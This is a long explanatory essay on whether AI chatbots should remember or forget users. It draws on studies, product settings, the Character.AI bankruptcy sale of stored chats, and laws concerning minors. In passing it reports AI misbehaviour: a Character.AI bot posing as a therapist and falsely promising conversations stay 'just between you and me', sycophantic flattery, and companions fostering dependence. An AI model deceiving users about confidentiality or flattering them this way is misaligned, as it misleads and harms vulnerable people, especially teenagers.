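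The comparison probably exaggerates the benefit of memory. The researchers did not assign people at random, and the two versions ran in different districts. They also excluded 27 people from the memory group because CareCall never mentioned an earlier conversation to them during the ten weeks. People who say little about their health give the chatbot little to bring up, so the exclusion may have removed less talkative users from that group only. Memory also changed what people talked about. People in the memory group gave details about exercise in 11.6% of calls, compared with 22.3% in the other group, perhaps because calls were limited to 15 exchanges.

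The CareCall questions that drew out medical details also made people feel cared for. One man put off errands to be home for his Tuesday call. An 81-year-old woman said the questions about her toothache felt more caring than people did, and pointed out that her family could not remember everything. An advocate of forgetting might see this as the start of dependence, while the officials who run the service might think it is working as intended. It would be hard to remove the affection while keeping the medical benefit of asking about someone's toothache.

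*Giving Social Robots a Conversational Memory for Motivational Experience Sharing* (Saravanan, Tsfasman and colleagues, 2022) reports a randomised experiment that found a narrower benefit. In three sessions at least a day apart, 79 adults talked over Zoom to a virtual robot head. Each participant chose to cut down on either calories or sugar. In the second and third sessions, the robot referred to no earlier events with one group, a single event with another, and several different events with the third. For instance, it might remind someone that they had felt nervous at the start, then encourage them to be more optimistic.

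Participants' motivation to change their diet rose significantly more in the group that heard varied references than in either of the other two. But 81.5% of that group reached their goal, compared with 88.5% in each of the others. With 26 or 27 people per group, that gap is about two people and was not significant. The groups also rated the robot similarly for likeability and intelligence.

The experiment tested whether reminders of earlier remarks add anything. It did not test what happens when a coach forgets the person's goals, because the robot reviewed goals and progress with everyone. The reminders seem to have made people more enthusiastic without changing what they ate, though most participants succeeded anyway and three sessions left little time for a difference to appear.

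Data from ordinary medical calls are harder to interpret. In *Multicall Memory in an AI Care Agent for Chronic Care Management*, Sanz Ausin, Chaurasia and colleagues analysed 4,415 calls between an AI and 4,189 mostly older American patients. Nearly all the researchers worked for the company that makes the AI. Each memory the AI mentioned was associated with a call 2.47 minutes longer, or 0.54 minutes longer among completed calls. The memories may not have caused this, because longer calls give the AI more chances to mention them. Patients were no more satisfied when the AI used memories, but it did so in only about 250 calls, so the researchers could easily have missed an effect.

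### Tutoring

A tutor can remember a pupil's mistakes without remembering anything else about the pupil. In a common method called Bayesian knowledge tracing, software stores the probability that a pupil has mastered each skill and updates it after every answer. Suppose it starts at 50% for factorising. A pupil who has mastered factorising still gets 10% of questions wrong, and one who has not gets 80% wrong. If the girl who quarrelled with Maya gets a question wrong, the probability that she has mastered the skill becomes:

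(0.5 × 0.1) ÷ (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.8) = 0.11

A second wrong answer reduces it to less than 2%. The full method also allows for what she learns between questions.

A tutor that lost this record could rebuild it by testing her again. At two questions per skill, a course with 20 skills would take 40 questions, which could use up a whole lesson. The record probably wouldn't make her feel close to the tutor, since it is only a list of skills and probabilities.

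There is little direct evidence on what tutors should remember. Saravanan and colleagues describe an older experiment by Kasap and Magnenat-Thalmann with an agent that remembered a learner's performance and emotional state. People learned more from a supportive agent with memory than from an unsupportive one without it, although memory had no significant effect on their motivation. Because the agents differed in both supportiveness and memory, it is unclear which improved learning.

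The larger experiments with a robot maths tutor suggest that it could forget a pupil's hobbies with little harm to learning. To measure how much learning suffers when the tutor forgets a pupil's mistakes, researchers could give two groups the same tutor for a term and delete one group's error records after each lesson.

### The burden of repeating oneself

Disabled people may lose more than most when a chatbot forgets, because a disability can affect almost everything they ask for. Someone who cannot climb stairs needs different advice about hotels, exercise and jobs. Researchers have hardly measured this loss, and the closest evidence comes from CareCall users with long-term illnesses.

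One man told the version of CareCall without memory that he had been in hospital with diabetes. When he later mentioned a doctor's appointment, it asked whether everything was all right, and after a pause he explained that he needed insulin. A woman with severe leg pain sighed when it asked whether she exercised regularly, because she could hardly walk. When it asked about pain in a later call, she told it to stop, since she was always in pain.

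Memory could also frustrate people. Some disliked being asked about the same incurable condition every week because it reminded them that they would not get better. They needed CareCall to remember the condition but raise it less often.

The time lost is easier to estimate than the frustration. Someone who types 40 words a minute can enter a 200-word description of their needs in five minutes. A person who selects letters with their eyes at eight words a minute would take 25 minutes. Over 100 conversations, the first person would spend about eight hours repeating the description and the second about 42.

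Users can avoid most of this by saving the description once, for example in ChatGPT's custom instructions, which work without any memory of past conversations. But OpenAI's *Temporary chat in ChatGPT* says that a temporary chat without personalisation ignores custom instructions as well as memories. Someone who wants a conversation free of old disclosures therefore also loses the note that they use a screen reader. A filter on sensitive information can cause a similar problem if it excludes health, as Claude's does by default.

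A saved note works less well for a long project, such as a novel whose plot changes every week or a dispute with a landlord, because the user has to keep it up to date. Someone with memory loss or severe fatigue may be unable to do that.

### Danger that builds over several conversations

Forgetting can also hide danger that no single conversation reveals. Suppose a man tells a chatbot on Monday that a former colleague has ruined his life. On Thursday he opens a new conversation and asks how to find someone's home address. The request looks ordinary to a chatbot that doesn't remember Monday's conversation.

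Distress can build in the same way. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes a 29-year-old woman who, before her death, told the chatbot about her suicidal thoughts but did not tell her therapist, parents or best friend. In the autumn of 2024 her parents knew that she was anxious and sleeping badly, and assumed her job search was the cause. Her case shows that a chatbot can have information about a person's danger that nobody close to them has, though it does not show that a better memory in the chatbot would have saved her.

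OpenAI acknowledged in 2025 that its safeguards could become less reliable as a conversation grew longer, and said it was working on protection across separate chats, according to THE Journal's *OpenAI to Enhance ChatGPT Safety Features* (2025). It later introduced safety summaries as part of that protection. A specialised model writes these notes about signs of danger, and OpenAI keeps them for a limited time.

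OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reports tests that simulated high-risk situations. When the warning signs were spread over several conversations, the updates to ChatGPT improved the rate of safe responses by 39% for suicide and self-harm and by 52% for harm to others. OpenAI does not give the starting rates, so the size of the benefit is unclear. If 39% is a relative increase, the rate might have risen from 60% to 83%, or from 20% to 28%.

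In ordinary chats, people had no meaningful preference between replies produced with and without the summaries. People are unlikely to feel closer to a chatbot because of a memory that makes no noticeable difference to its conversation. A company could therefore remove the memories that make a chatbot seem like a friend and keep some of those that protect users.

Other safeguards depend on what the company retains, even if the model cannot recall it. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) says that trained staff review flagged accounts and consider patterns of behaviour over time. In rare cases, when a teenager with a linked account shows signs of acute distress, OpenAI may alert the parents without giving them access to the conversations. Deleting every transcript overnight would protect teenagers' privacy but leave reviewers unable to see patterns over time. OpenAI may keep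 temporary chats for up to 30 days for safety purposes, but that is too short a period to reveal a decline over three months.

Remembering a crisis does not ensure a good response to it. In *Remembering Is Not Enough*, Min, Chandra and colleagues (2026) tested an assistant with memory in 14,256 simulations of 60 sessions each, based on the chat histories of 22 people. In two-thirds of the simulations, they inserted a crisis halfway through, involving suicidal thoughts, self-harm or severe anxiety. Mental health professionals helped define good support after a crisis.

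When the simulated user never mentioned the crisis again, the assistant often left out support that the clinicians expected. This happened in 59% of the assessed sessions for suicidal thoughts, 61% for self-harm and 83% for anxiety. The most common omissions were following up and helping to plan the next steps. These omission rates fell to 31%, 38% and 67% when the user returned to the subject. The assistant had a memory system, but it still relied heavily on the user to bring the crisis up.

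The assistant could also treat someone as if they were still in crisis. In the anxiety simulations where the user did not mention the subject again, 42% of its advice to users ready for longer-term help was still short-term advice about calming down. Min and colleagues did not test a version without memory, so their results do not measure how much protection forgetting would remove. But an assistant without memory could not have followed up unless the user mentioned the crisis again.

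Forgetting also makes it harder for people to use an AI to restrain themselves. Someone trying to give up gambling might ask a chatbot, on a good day, never to discuss betting odds with them. If it forgets, they have to repeat the request on a day when they want to bet. But a permanent setting could enforce this limit without storing any conversations, and would probably be more reliable than memory.

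### When memories make answers worse

Memory does not always make an assistant more useful. In the four-week trial with British adults, it had no detectable effect on how helpful people found the chatbot. Memories can also influence answers to unrelated questions, a problem that Pulipaka and colleagues call cross-domain leakage. For example, an assistant might bring a user's bad experiences at school into its answer about a headache. The median model in their tests made this mistake in 53% of cases. As with their tests of sycophancy, the everyday rate is probably much lower.

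GPT-5.2 had the least leakage, but Claude Opus 4.5 was best at using helpful memories. Across the 18 models, scores on the two tests were only weakly related. A company that chose a model for its low leakage might therefore get one that also fails to use important memories, such as a user's allergy.

*Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (Hannoon, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tests ways to reduce leakage by changing how seven models receive the same memories. One method sorts the memories under headings such as health, education and finance, adding new headings where needed. Another passes on only memories worded like the question, a filter that Pulipaka and colleagues had tried against sycophancy.

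| What the model receives | Irrelevant memories affect the answer | Model fails to use helpful memories properly |
|---|---|---|
| All memories in a plain list | 56.2% | 23.3% |
| All memories under headings | About 47% | 20.7% |
| Only memories similar to the question | 24.4% | 71.3% |
| No memories | 0% | 100% |

The last row follows from having no memory and was not part of the experiment. Sorting the memories modestly improved both measures, although it barely changed sycophancy. Filtering by similarity prevented more than half of the leakage but again discarded much of what the model needed.

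These figures allow a rough estimate of when memory is worth having. Let *p* be the share of a user's questions that a memory would help with, and suppose that both kinds of mistake are equally bad. Without memory, the model fails on all of those questions, so its failure rate is *p*. With a plain list, the failure rate is 0.233*p* + 0.562(1 − *p*), which is lower than *p* only when *p* is above about 42%. Putting the memories under headings lowers that threshold to about 37%.

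In ordinary use, the threshold should be much lower. If irrelevant memories spoiled only 5% of answers and the other failure rate stayed the same, a plain list would be worth having once memory helped with about 6% of questions. The two mistakes also differ in severity. Forgetting a nut allergy could be fatal, while an irrelevant remark about someone's hobby is usually only annoying. People who mostly ask unrelated factual questions may lose little without memory, but someone managing an illness could lose a lot.

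### One pupil's memories

Suppose the girl who quarrelled with Maya uses the same chatbot for help with algebra and for company. After a few months it might have stored the ten items below. The answers in the table are judgements about what each item could do, not measurements.

| What the chatbot remembers | Helps with algebra | Helps protect her | Deepens the bond |
|---|---|---|---|
| She forgets to change the sign when she moves a term | Yes | No | No |
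| She can expand brackets but not factorise | Yes | No | No |
| She learns better from worked examples than from rules | Yes | No | No |
| She has a maths test on Friday | Yes | No | Yes |
| She thinks she is hopeless at maths | Yes | No | Yes |
| She asked it to end their chats at ten at night | No | Yes | No |
| She has dreaded going to school for three weeks | No | Yes | Yes |
| She has skipped lunch since the quarrel | No | Yes | Yes |
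| Her dog is called Biscuit | No | No | Yes |
| They have a running joke about her goalkeeping | No | No | Yes |

Five items help with algebra, and three others help protect her. Two items from each group could also deepen the bond. The dog's name and the joke could too, and that is their main effect.

Most of what a tutor needs to remember, such as a student's mistakes with minus signs, is therefore easy to separate from friendship because it is not very personal. The information needed to protect her is harder to separate, because the signs that she is in trouble are mostly things she would tell a friend, and a chatbot that asks about them will seem more like one.

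A filter on emotional disclosures would leave her algebra lessons almost unchanged but could remove two of the three protective items. It would keep the dog's name and the joke, since neither is sensitive. Limiting memory to schoolwork would remove the name and the joke, but also the protective items.

A separate safety record could store details that might help protect the user while keeping them out of everyday conversation. The chatbot would not ask about Maya on Thursday, but if the girl wrote that she could not cope any more, it could consider the last three weeks. The record would have to cover more than OpenAI's current safety summaries, which focus on suicide, self-harm and harm to others and might not include three weeks of skipped lunches.

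## Partial forgetting, product settings and law

A chatbot can remember some things and forget others. In 2026, researchers built prototypes that keep some kinds of information out of memory or limit when a companion chatbot may mention what it remembers. Companies offer cruder memory controls, and a few lawmakers have begun to consider chatbot memory. Partial forgetting could preserve much of the help that total forgetting removes, but users may also stay attached to the chatbot.

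### Keeping sensitive conversations out of memory

People who want a chatbot to forget something often can't tell whether it has. In Xu and colleagues' survey, some respondents had confided in an AI while distressed, drunk or short of sleep. Others had deleted what they shared but still wondered whether it was "truly gone". The survey recruited only people who had wanted an AI to forget something, so it does not show how common the worry is.

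The same doubts came up when 15 adults tried FENCE, the researchers' filter for keeping chosen categories out of memory. Each did one task twice, once with FENCE and once with an ordinary memory system, using a fictional problem based on something they had wanted an AI to forget. With the ordinary system, only three found the memory settings on their own. Seven asked the chatbot to forget, and two deleted the conversation. One participant deleted both the conversation and the memories to "cover my bases", and still wasn't sure that the AI could no longer use the information. It was sensible to be cautious, because a memory can remain after the chat it came from is deleted.

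Participants liked FENCE because it acted before anything entered memory. Twelve of the 15 understood its memory better than the ordinary system's, and the median trust rating rose from 3 to 4. FENCE did not significantly reduce mental effort, apparently because people had less to clean up but more to configure. Each session lasted about an hour, and the researchers did not measure attachment.

FENCE might weaken attachment more than the filters that companies use now. Its 15 categories include loneliness, negative self-image and tension with friends, and it keeps all of them out of memory unless the user deselects some. It would therefore exclude the girl's conversation about Maya and a later one in which she called herself hopeless at maths. But participants felt more at ease sharing personal matters when they knew the system would not store what they said. If the girl confided more each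 night for that reason, she could grow attached to the chatbot even though it never remembered what she told it.

A filter also makes mistakes. Xu and colleagues tested four models on 1,300 messages that three researchers had labelled by category. Gemini 3.8 Flash found 94.4% of the labels, and Qwen3.5-9B, the small model that FENCE itself runs, found 81.7%. These rates look high, but misses add up. Suppose the girl makes one sensitive disclosure in each of ten conversations, and each miss is independent of the others. The chance that at least one disclosure reaches memory is:

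1 − 0.944¹⁰ = 44% for Gemini

1 − 0.817¹⁰ = 87% for Qwen

The true risk may be lower, since most conversations would contain more than one clue. But a single leak could be enough for the chatbot to ask about Maya.

About a third of the labels that Gemini and Qwen assigned were wrong, and a false alarm can lose useful material because FENCE excludes the whole conversation. One participant pointed out that a novelist might want the AI to remember a character's traumatic past, and that a long-running chat can contain months of unrelated material. Another suggested removing only the sensitive details, so that a tutor could remember the date of the girl's maths test but forget the quarrel.

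FENCE treats recall and retention separately, unlike most products. By default, it puts a sensitive conversation into a "vanishing" state, which excludes it from memory at once and deletes it from the app's database after 24 hours. The user can extend the 24 hours to a week, or choose a "protected" state that keeps the conversation in the history but out of memory. The prototype sends messages to Google's Gemini to generate replies, so deleting the app's copy would not affect what Google kept. Xu and colleagues leave threats from the provider, such as training on users' data or a security breach, outside the scope of their design.

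### Deciding when to mention a memory

Another compromise lets the companion keep a memory but limits when the companion can mention it. *Before Bringing It Up* draws on interviews with 14 users of companion apps and similar products, eight of whom talked mainly about memory. They often complained about timing. One was happily singing karaoke when a companion asked "are you okay?" because the user had been in a low mood two days earlier. Another wanted an iced drink and got a reminder to avoid cold things.

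The researchers used these complaints to design Reconsider, a set of instructions that the model follows before it replies. The model checks whether a memory is still true, whether the user permits its use, whether it would add anything, whether the present moment justifies it, and how much of it to use. The model then ignores the memory, lets it shape the reply silently, mentions it, or asks the user first. For example, if the girl had said she was done talking about Maya, the chatbot should not raise the subject on Thursday, even if it still had the whole story stored.

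To test Reconsider, the researchers had five models reply to 80 scenarios with and without it. Two other language models then judged the 400 pairs of replies. Replies written with Reconsider won 60 more comparisons than they lost with one judge (a net 15 percentage points) and 92 more with the other (23 points). The advantage was not statistically clear for GPT or Claude, and the judges' scores varied with the model family that wrote the reply. No human users rated the replies, so the test does not show that people would prefer those written with Reconsider.

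The study did not measure attachment either, but the interviews suggest that using memories tactfully could increase it. One user said that when a companion remembered something unprompted, "It feels like he is a real person." Another valued a character who silently repeated a familiar gesture instead of announcing that he remembered it. Clumsy reminders can break the illusion of talking to a person, and Reconsider would remove many of them. It might therefore protect people from painful subjects but also make the companion harder to give up.

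Reconsider's instructions also leave the memories in the model's input, so a companion could still use them if it misapplied the checks or its operator changed the instructions.

### Limits on dependence as well as memory

*Relic and Gumi* (Verì, 2026) describes a design intended to limit both memory and dependence. Gumi is a companion character with her own fictional life, and Relic is the software meant to control what she can remember and say. She can recall only what users have confirmed in their own words. Each memory has an expiry date, a record of how often she has used it, and a note of whether she may follow up on it. This memory is off by default.

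Relic also keeps safety information from the character, Gumi. Signs of risk go to researchers, while Gumi is told only to slow down or contact the user less. This resembles a separate safety record kept out of everyday conversation.

Other rules target dependence directly. The design treats it as a failure if Gumi makes users feel guilty for being away or suggests that they need nobody else. Gumi may also skip a scheduled message. If a sign of dependence appears, the system is supposed to suspend Gumi automatically. That last rule could backfire, because the users most likely to trigger it are also the most likely to grieve when a companion suddenly disappears.

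Verì tested the design for about a month with two users, Verì and an adult from Verì's personal network. Verì filled in a yes-or-no checklist of problems, including dependency, and marked none. With only two users and no comparison version of Gumi, the pilot can't show whether the controls prevented anything. A yes-or-no question would also miss a bond that grew slowly. Some of Gumi's live messages bypassed parts of the control system. Relic is best read as a detailed proposal that others could test.

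### What companies offer teenagers and parents

OpenAI's *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT* explains that a parent whose account is linked to a teenager's can turn off the "Reference saved memories" setting. It is on by default where it is available, although it may be off in some regions. Some psychiatrists want it off by default.

ChatGPT has a second memory setting that lets it draw on past chats. According to OpenAI's *How does “Reference saved memories” work?*, users can turn on saved memories alone, both settings, or neither. A parent who turns off saved memories should therefore end both kinds of recall. But OpenAI can still use a teenager's conversations to improve its models. A separate setting controls this and is also on by default, so a parent worried about privacy has to turn it off too.

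A teenager can also refuse parental controls, because both sides must agree to link their accounts, as TechRadar's *ChatGPT is getting parental controls starting today* explains. OpenAI notifies the parents if the teenager disconnects later. The controls may work well in a family that has talked about them, but they do little for a teenager whose parents don't know the chatbot exists.

When OpenAI determines that a teen is now an adult, it turns off the parental controls and unlinks the accounts, according to Engadget's *How to set up ChatGPT's parental controls to protect your teen*. Suppose the girl's parents had kept memory off from age 14. If she turned it on at 18 and her old chats were still there, ChatGPT could build a picture of her from four years of adolescence. A rule like Claude's for paused memory would prevent this.

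To make ChatGPT forget the quarrel, the girl would have to delete both the saved memory and the chat in which she first mentioned it. OpenAI also tells users to check the memory summary, archived chats, uploaded files and connected apps. Few of the adults in Xu and colleagues' study found even a simple memory page, so a distressed teenager may well miss one of these places. OpenAI may also keep logs of deleted memories for up to 30 days.

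Other companies mainly restrict access instead of memory. Meta bars teenagers from its AI characters unless a parent approves, according to *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, a report from the American technology-policy think tank ITIF. Anthropic's terms in 2025 required Claude's users to be at least 18. An age limit like this avoids the question of what the memory default should be for minors, except for those who lie about their age to get in. Account holders can switch memory off in Gemini and Claude, but only if they know the setting exists.

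Giella reports in *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data* that Character.AI stopped under-18s from holding open-ended conversations with its characters in 2025. This change went further than any of the memory controls above, but it did not remove the company's records.

### The sale of Character.AI's stored conversations

Character.AI filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, according to the court notice reproduced in *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). Chapter 11 is an American procedure that lets a company keep operating while it reorganises or sells its assets under court supervision. Character.AI's archive of conversations was among its most sensitive assets. The company stored every exchange on its servers, according to TechSpot's *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats*.

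Forty-two attorneys general challenged the planned sale of Character.AI users' chats in November. According to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users’ Private Chats* (2026), the sale covered chat histories from more than 21 million American accounts, over 2.1 million of them registered to minors. The archive links each chat to the user's profile and internet address, and contains risk scores that Character.AI gave to users it had flagged. Some chats concern self-harm, eating disorders or suicidal thoughts, and some took place with characters posing as therapists.

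The attorneys general objected that the buyer would not have to honour requests to delete data or follow Character.AI's privacy policy, which had promised not to sell personal information for money. *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday* (Hong, 2026) reports that the first offer was $10 million and placed no privacy limits on the buyer. *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent* (Rijo, 2026) explains that the offer also required a court order to transfer the chats without asking users for consent again. The bidder, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition, was a day old when Character.AI chose its offer to open the auction. *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that a judge later made Character.AI reveal that an investment firm, Octave Advisors, was behind the bidder.

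The terms have since changed. Character.AI announced in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) that Smirks and Pangs won the auction with a bid of more than $32 million. The company says the buyer will not receive under-18s' accounts or the associated data. Adults' accounts and chat histories will transfer so that people can keep using them. The court still has to approve the sale and has scheduled a hearing for 7 and 8 December 2026.

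The case shows why limiting recall is not enough. Teenagers on Character.AI had lost their open-ended chats a year earlier, so no character could use those conversations to seem closer to them. Yet the company still had the records, and its bankruptcy exposed those records to a risk unrelated to how the characters behaved. If Character.AI had kept conversations for only 30 days, it would have held about 4% (30 ÷ 730) of the history of someone who had chatted steadily for two years.

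The new exclusion also has gaps. A 15-year-old who registered as an adult would count as an adult unless Character.AI had detected the false age. If someone confided in a character at 16 and is now 19, those messages may also go to the buyer. The announcement includes no commitment to delete any data, including the minors' data kept out of the sale.

But deleting everything would have hurt people too. Many adults want to keep their characters and shared history, and some users of other apps have grieved when a company took these away. Character.AI could ask each adult whether to move, download or delete their history. For people who don't reply, deletion would protect privacy better, while a transfer would preserve more relationships.

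Character.AI's models are a harder problem, because they are also for sale and deleting transcripts does not undo any training already done on those transcripts. In *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data*, Jones (2026) argues that the company may have built its models from data it had no right to collect, and that the court should pause the sale until it knows how they were made. Jones also describes a test in which a Character.AI chatbot posing as a therapist told researchers that whatever they shared would stay "just between you and me", and a user who believed this would have had no reason to look for a way to delete the conversation.

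### How laws treat memory

American lawmakers have written many bills about chatbots but few about memory. ITIF counted nearly 100 state bills and several federal ones as of August 2026. The laws and bills it discusses mostly concern crisis procedures, warnings, age checks, advertising and manipulative rewards. For example, California's SB 243 requires companion chatbots to have a procedure for responding to suicidal thoughts and to remind minors every three hours to take a break. Colorado's HB 1263 prohibits giving minors points or rewards at unpredictable intervals to keep them engaged. Neither rule limits what a chatbot can remember.

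Some laws use memory to decide which products they cover. New York's law on AI companions, in force since November 2025, covers systems that simulate a sustained relationship by retaining information from earlier interactions to personalise later ones, asking unprompted questions about emotions, and sustaining a conversation about personal matters. The law requires a procedure for responding to suicidal thoughts and regular reminders that the companion is not human, but it does not require the companion to forget.

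Because New York's definition is based on memory, a literal reading might not cover an app that forgot its users each night, even if the app claimed to love them and begged them not to leave. The company would then avoid the law's other duties by removing the app's memory. A court might read the definition more broadly, but a better definition would cover any product designed for an ongoing relationship. California's comes closer because it covers systems that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship across several interactions. A character with a constant name and manner might do that without storing anything.

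The CHATBOT Act, a federal bill that Senators Ted Cruz and Brian Schatz introduced in April 2026, comes closest to setting a memory limit for children. According to ITIF, it would require parent-supervised family accounts for children under 13, with limits on time and memory. Many chatbots already exclude this age group, and the memory provision would not cover teenagers, who are the main focus of the debate about AI companions.

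ITIF also says that companies would collect logs of children's conversations under the CHATBOT Act. If so, the Act could increase the data companies keep even as it reduces what their chatbots recall. Parents might use the logs to spot a crisis, but a child could be in danger if an abusive parent read them. After the Character.AI case, lawmakers have reason to ask who would get the logs if the company failed. A short retention limit, with an exception for serious warning signs, would reduce that risk.

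Other bills would restrict access to AI companions altogether, without distinguishing those that remember users from those that don't. The federal GUARD Act, which passed a Senate committee unanimously in April 2026, would require age verification and ban AI companions for everyone under 18. A revised version of the CHAT Act, another federal bill, no longer requires a parent to register a child's account and instead relies on children to report their own age. California's legislature passed a bill restricting companion chatbots for minors, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

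Draft rules on humanlike AI that China's internet regulator published in December 2025 would give users an option to delete their chat history and let guardians ask a company to delete a child's. They would also require a guardian's consent before a minor could use an AI for emotional companionship, and a reminder to take a break after two hours of continuous use. The deletion provisions would limit retention when someone asks, but would not turn recall off by default.

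Under existing American law, companies generally cannot share personal information about a child under 13 without a parent's verified permission, as the attorneys general pointed out in the Character.AI case. This rule does not cover teenagers.

### Competing proposals for minors

The clearest call for a default limit on chatbot memory is in an open letter that the psychiatrist Allen Frances and two colleagues publicised in *Protecting Children From Chatbot Companions* (Psychiatric Times, 2025). About 1,200 people had signed it by then. The first of its 13 demands is a ban on companion products for under-18s, and the seventh is to "disable long-term memory by default". If lawmakers accepted both, the memory limit would matter mainly for general assistants such as ChatGPT, which minors could still use.

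The letter argues that AI companions exploit children's need for attachment and flatter them instead of challenging them. It offers no evidence that memory in particular causes these harms. Its demand is still modest because users could change the default, though some never would. The default's effect on teenagers is untested.

The letter also calls for companies to detect and interrupt emotional dependency. A system cannot detect that a teenager's use has tripled since September unless it keeps some information from September, but it could record the hours of use without storing any of the conversations. Lawmakers could accommodate both demands by allowing companies to retain records of use while keeping personal disclosures out of memory.

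The campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation proposes changing a different default, so that a minor's chatbot would start with a style that does not imitate a person. This has better experimental support than a memory default, since warmth did more than memory to make a chatbot seem like a friend in the four-week British trial. It would also apply in the first conversation, before there is anything to remember. But lonely or anxious teenagers seem to prefer the friendly style, and some might switch to a product with fewer safeguards to get it. Neither default would stop a chatbot from flattering users.

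ITIF opposes most broad restrictions. It argues that bans would cut young people off from support when no adult is available, and that checking everyone's age would force adults to give up privacy. It also expects age checks and time limits to face free-speech challenges under the US First Amendment. ITIF would rather give parents better controls and let them set a "child flag" on a device. Apps with age-restricted content would have to check for the flag.

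These objections are strong against a ban but weaker against turning memory off by default. A teenager whose chatbot forgets can still ask it for help at three in the morning. If the default applied to people of all ages, companies would not have to check anyone's age, and adults who wanted to be remembered could turn memory on.

ITIF's defence of sycophancy is less convincing. ITIF cites research showing that users prefer flattering models and argues that removing the flattery would remove one reason people use them. But people can enjoy flattering advice that leaves them less willing to apologise, so a teenager may like an answer that makes a quarrel worse.

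### False ages and pasted histories

Children can get around a rule by giving a false birth date, opening a second account or borrowing a parent's. They can also paste an old conversation into a new one, as some attached teenagers already do to rebuild a character. The table shows how these workarounds could affect the main proposals. Its entries are judgements based on how the systems work, not test results.

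| Proposal | If a child gives a false age | If a user pastes in an old conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Memory off by default for minors | The child gets the adult default | The chatbot can use the pasted text |
| Memory off by default for everyone | The default still applies, but the child can change it | The chatbot can use the pasted text |
| Non-personified style for minors | The child gets the adult style | The plain style may survive if it comes from training |
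| Ban on companion apps for minors | The child gets in unless the app detects the lie | The child may rebuild a companion on a general chatbot |
| Parental control over memory | It fails if the child opens an unlinked account | The chatbot can use the pasted text |
| Child flag on a device | It still works on that device | It has no effect on the text |

False ages are the more serious problem because one lie can defeat every protection that depends on the user being a minor. At Character.AI, a false age could also determine whether a child's conversations go to a new owner. Pasting takes more effort, so it mainly weakens memory limits for the most attached users.

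How a company builds a plain style also matters, because the British trial found that users can easily override written instructions. If a non-personified default consisted only of instructions, a teenager might undo it by asking the chatbot to act like a best friend or by pasting in a character description. Training the style into the model would make it harder to override, but the company would then need a different model or setting for adults.

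As ITIF notes, children can evade a time limit by opening another account. But a new account starts with no memories, so it would help a child evade a memory limit only if memory were on there. If memory were off by default for everyone, the child would still have to turn it on. That would stop few determined teenagers, but it would prevent a chatbot from building up a history of someone who never asked for one.

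Companies can also estimate a user's age instead of trusting a birth date. According to ITIF, OpenAI looks at signs such as how long an account has existed and what times of day someone uses it. If it wrongly places an adult in the version for under-18s, the adult can verify their age with a selfie. ITIF cites a 99.3% figure for one major face-scanning service's performance on 13- to 17-year-olds. But only people whom OpenAI's estimate has flagged as under 18 face the selfie check, so a 15-year-old whose habits look adult would keep the adult settings without taking one.

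Age estimation also depends on retained data. A company that deleted all of an account's data overnight would have little evidence that a user who claimed to be 20 was usually online just after school.
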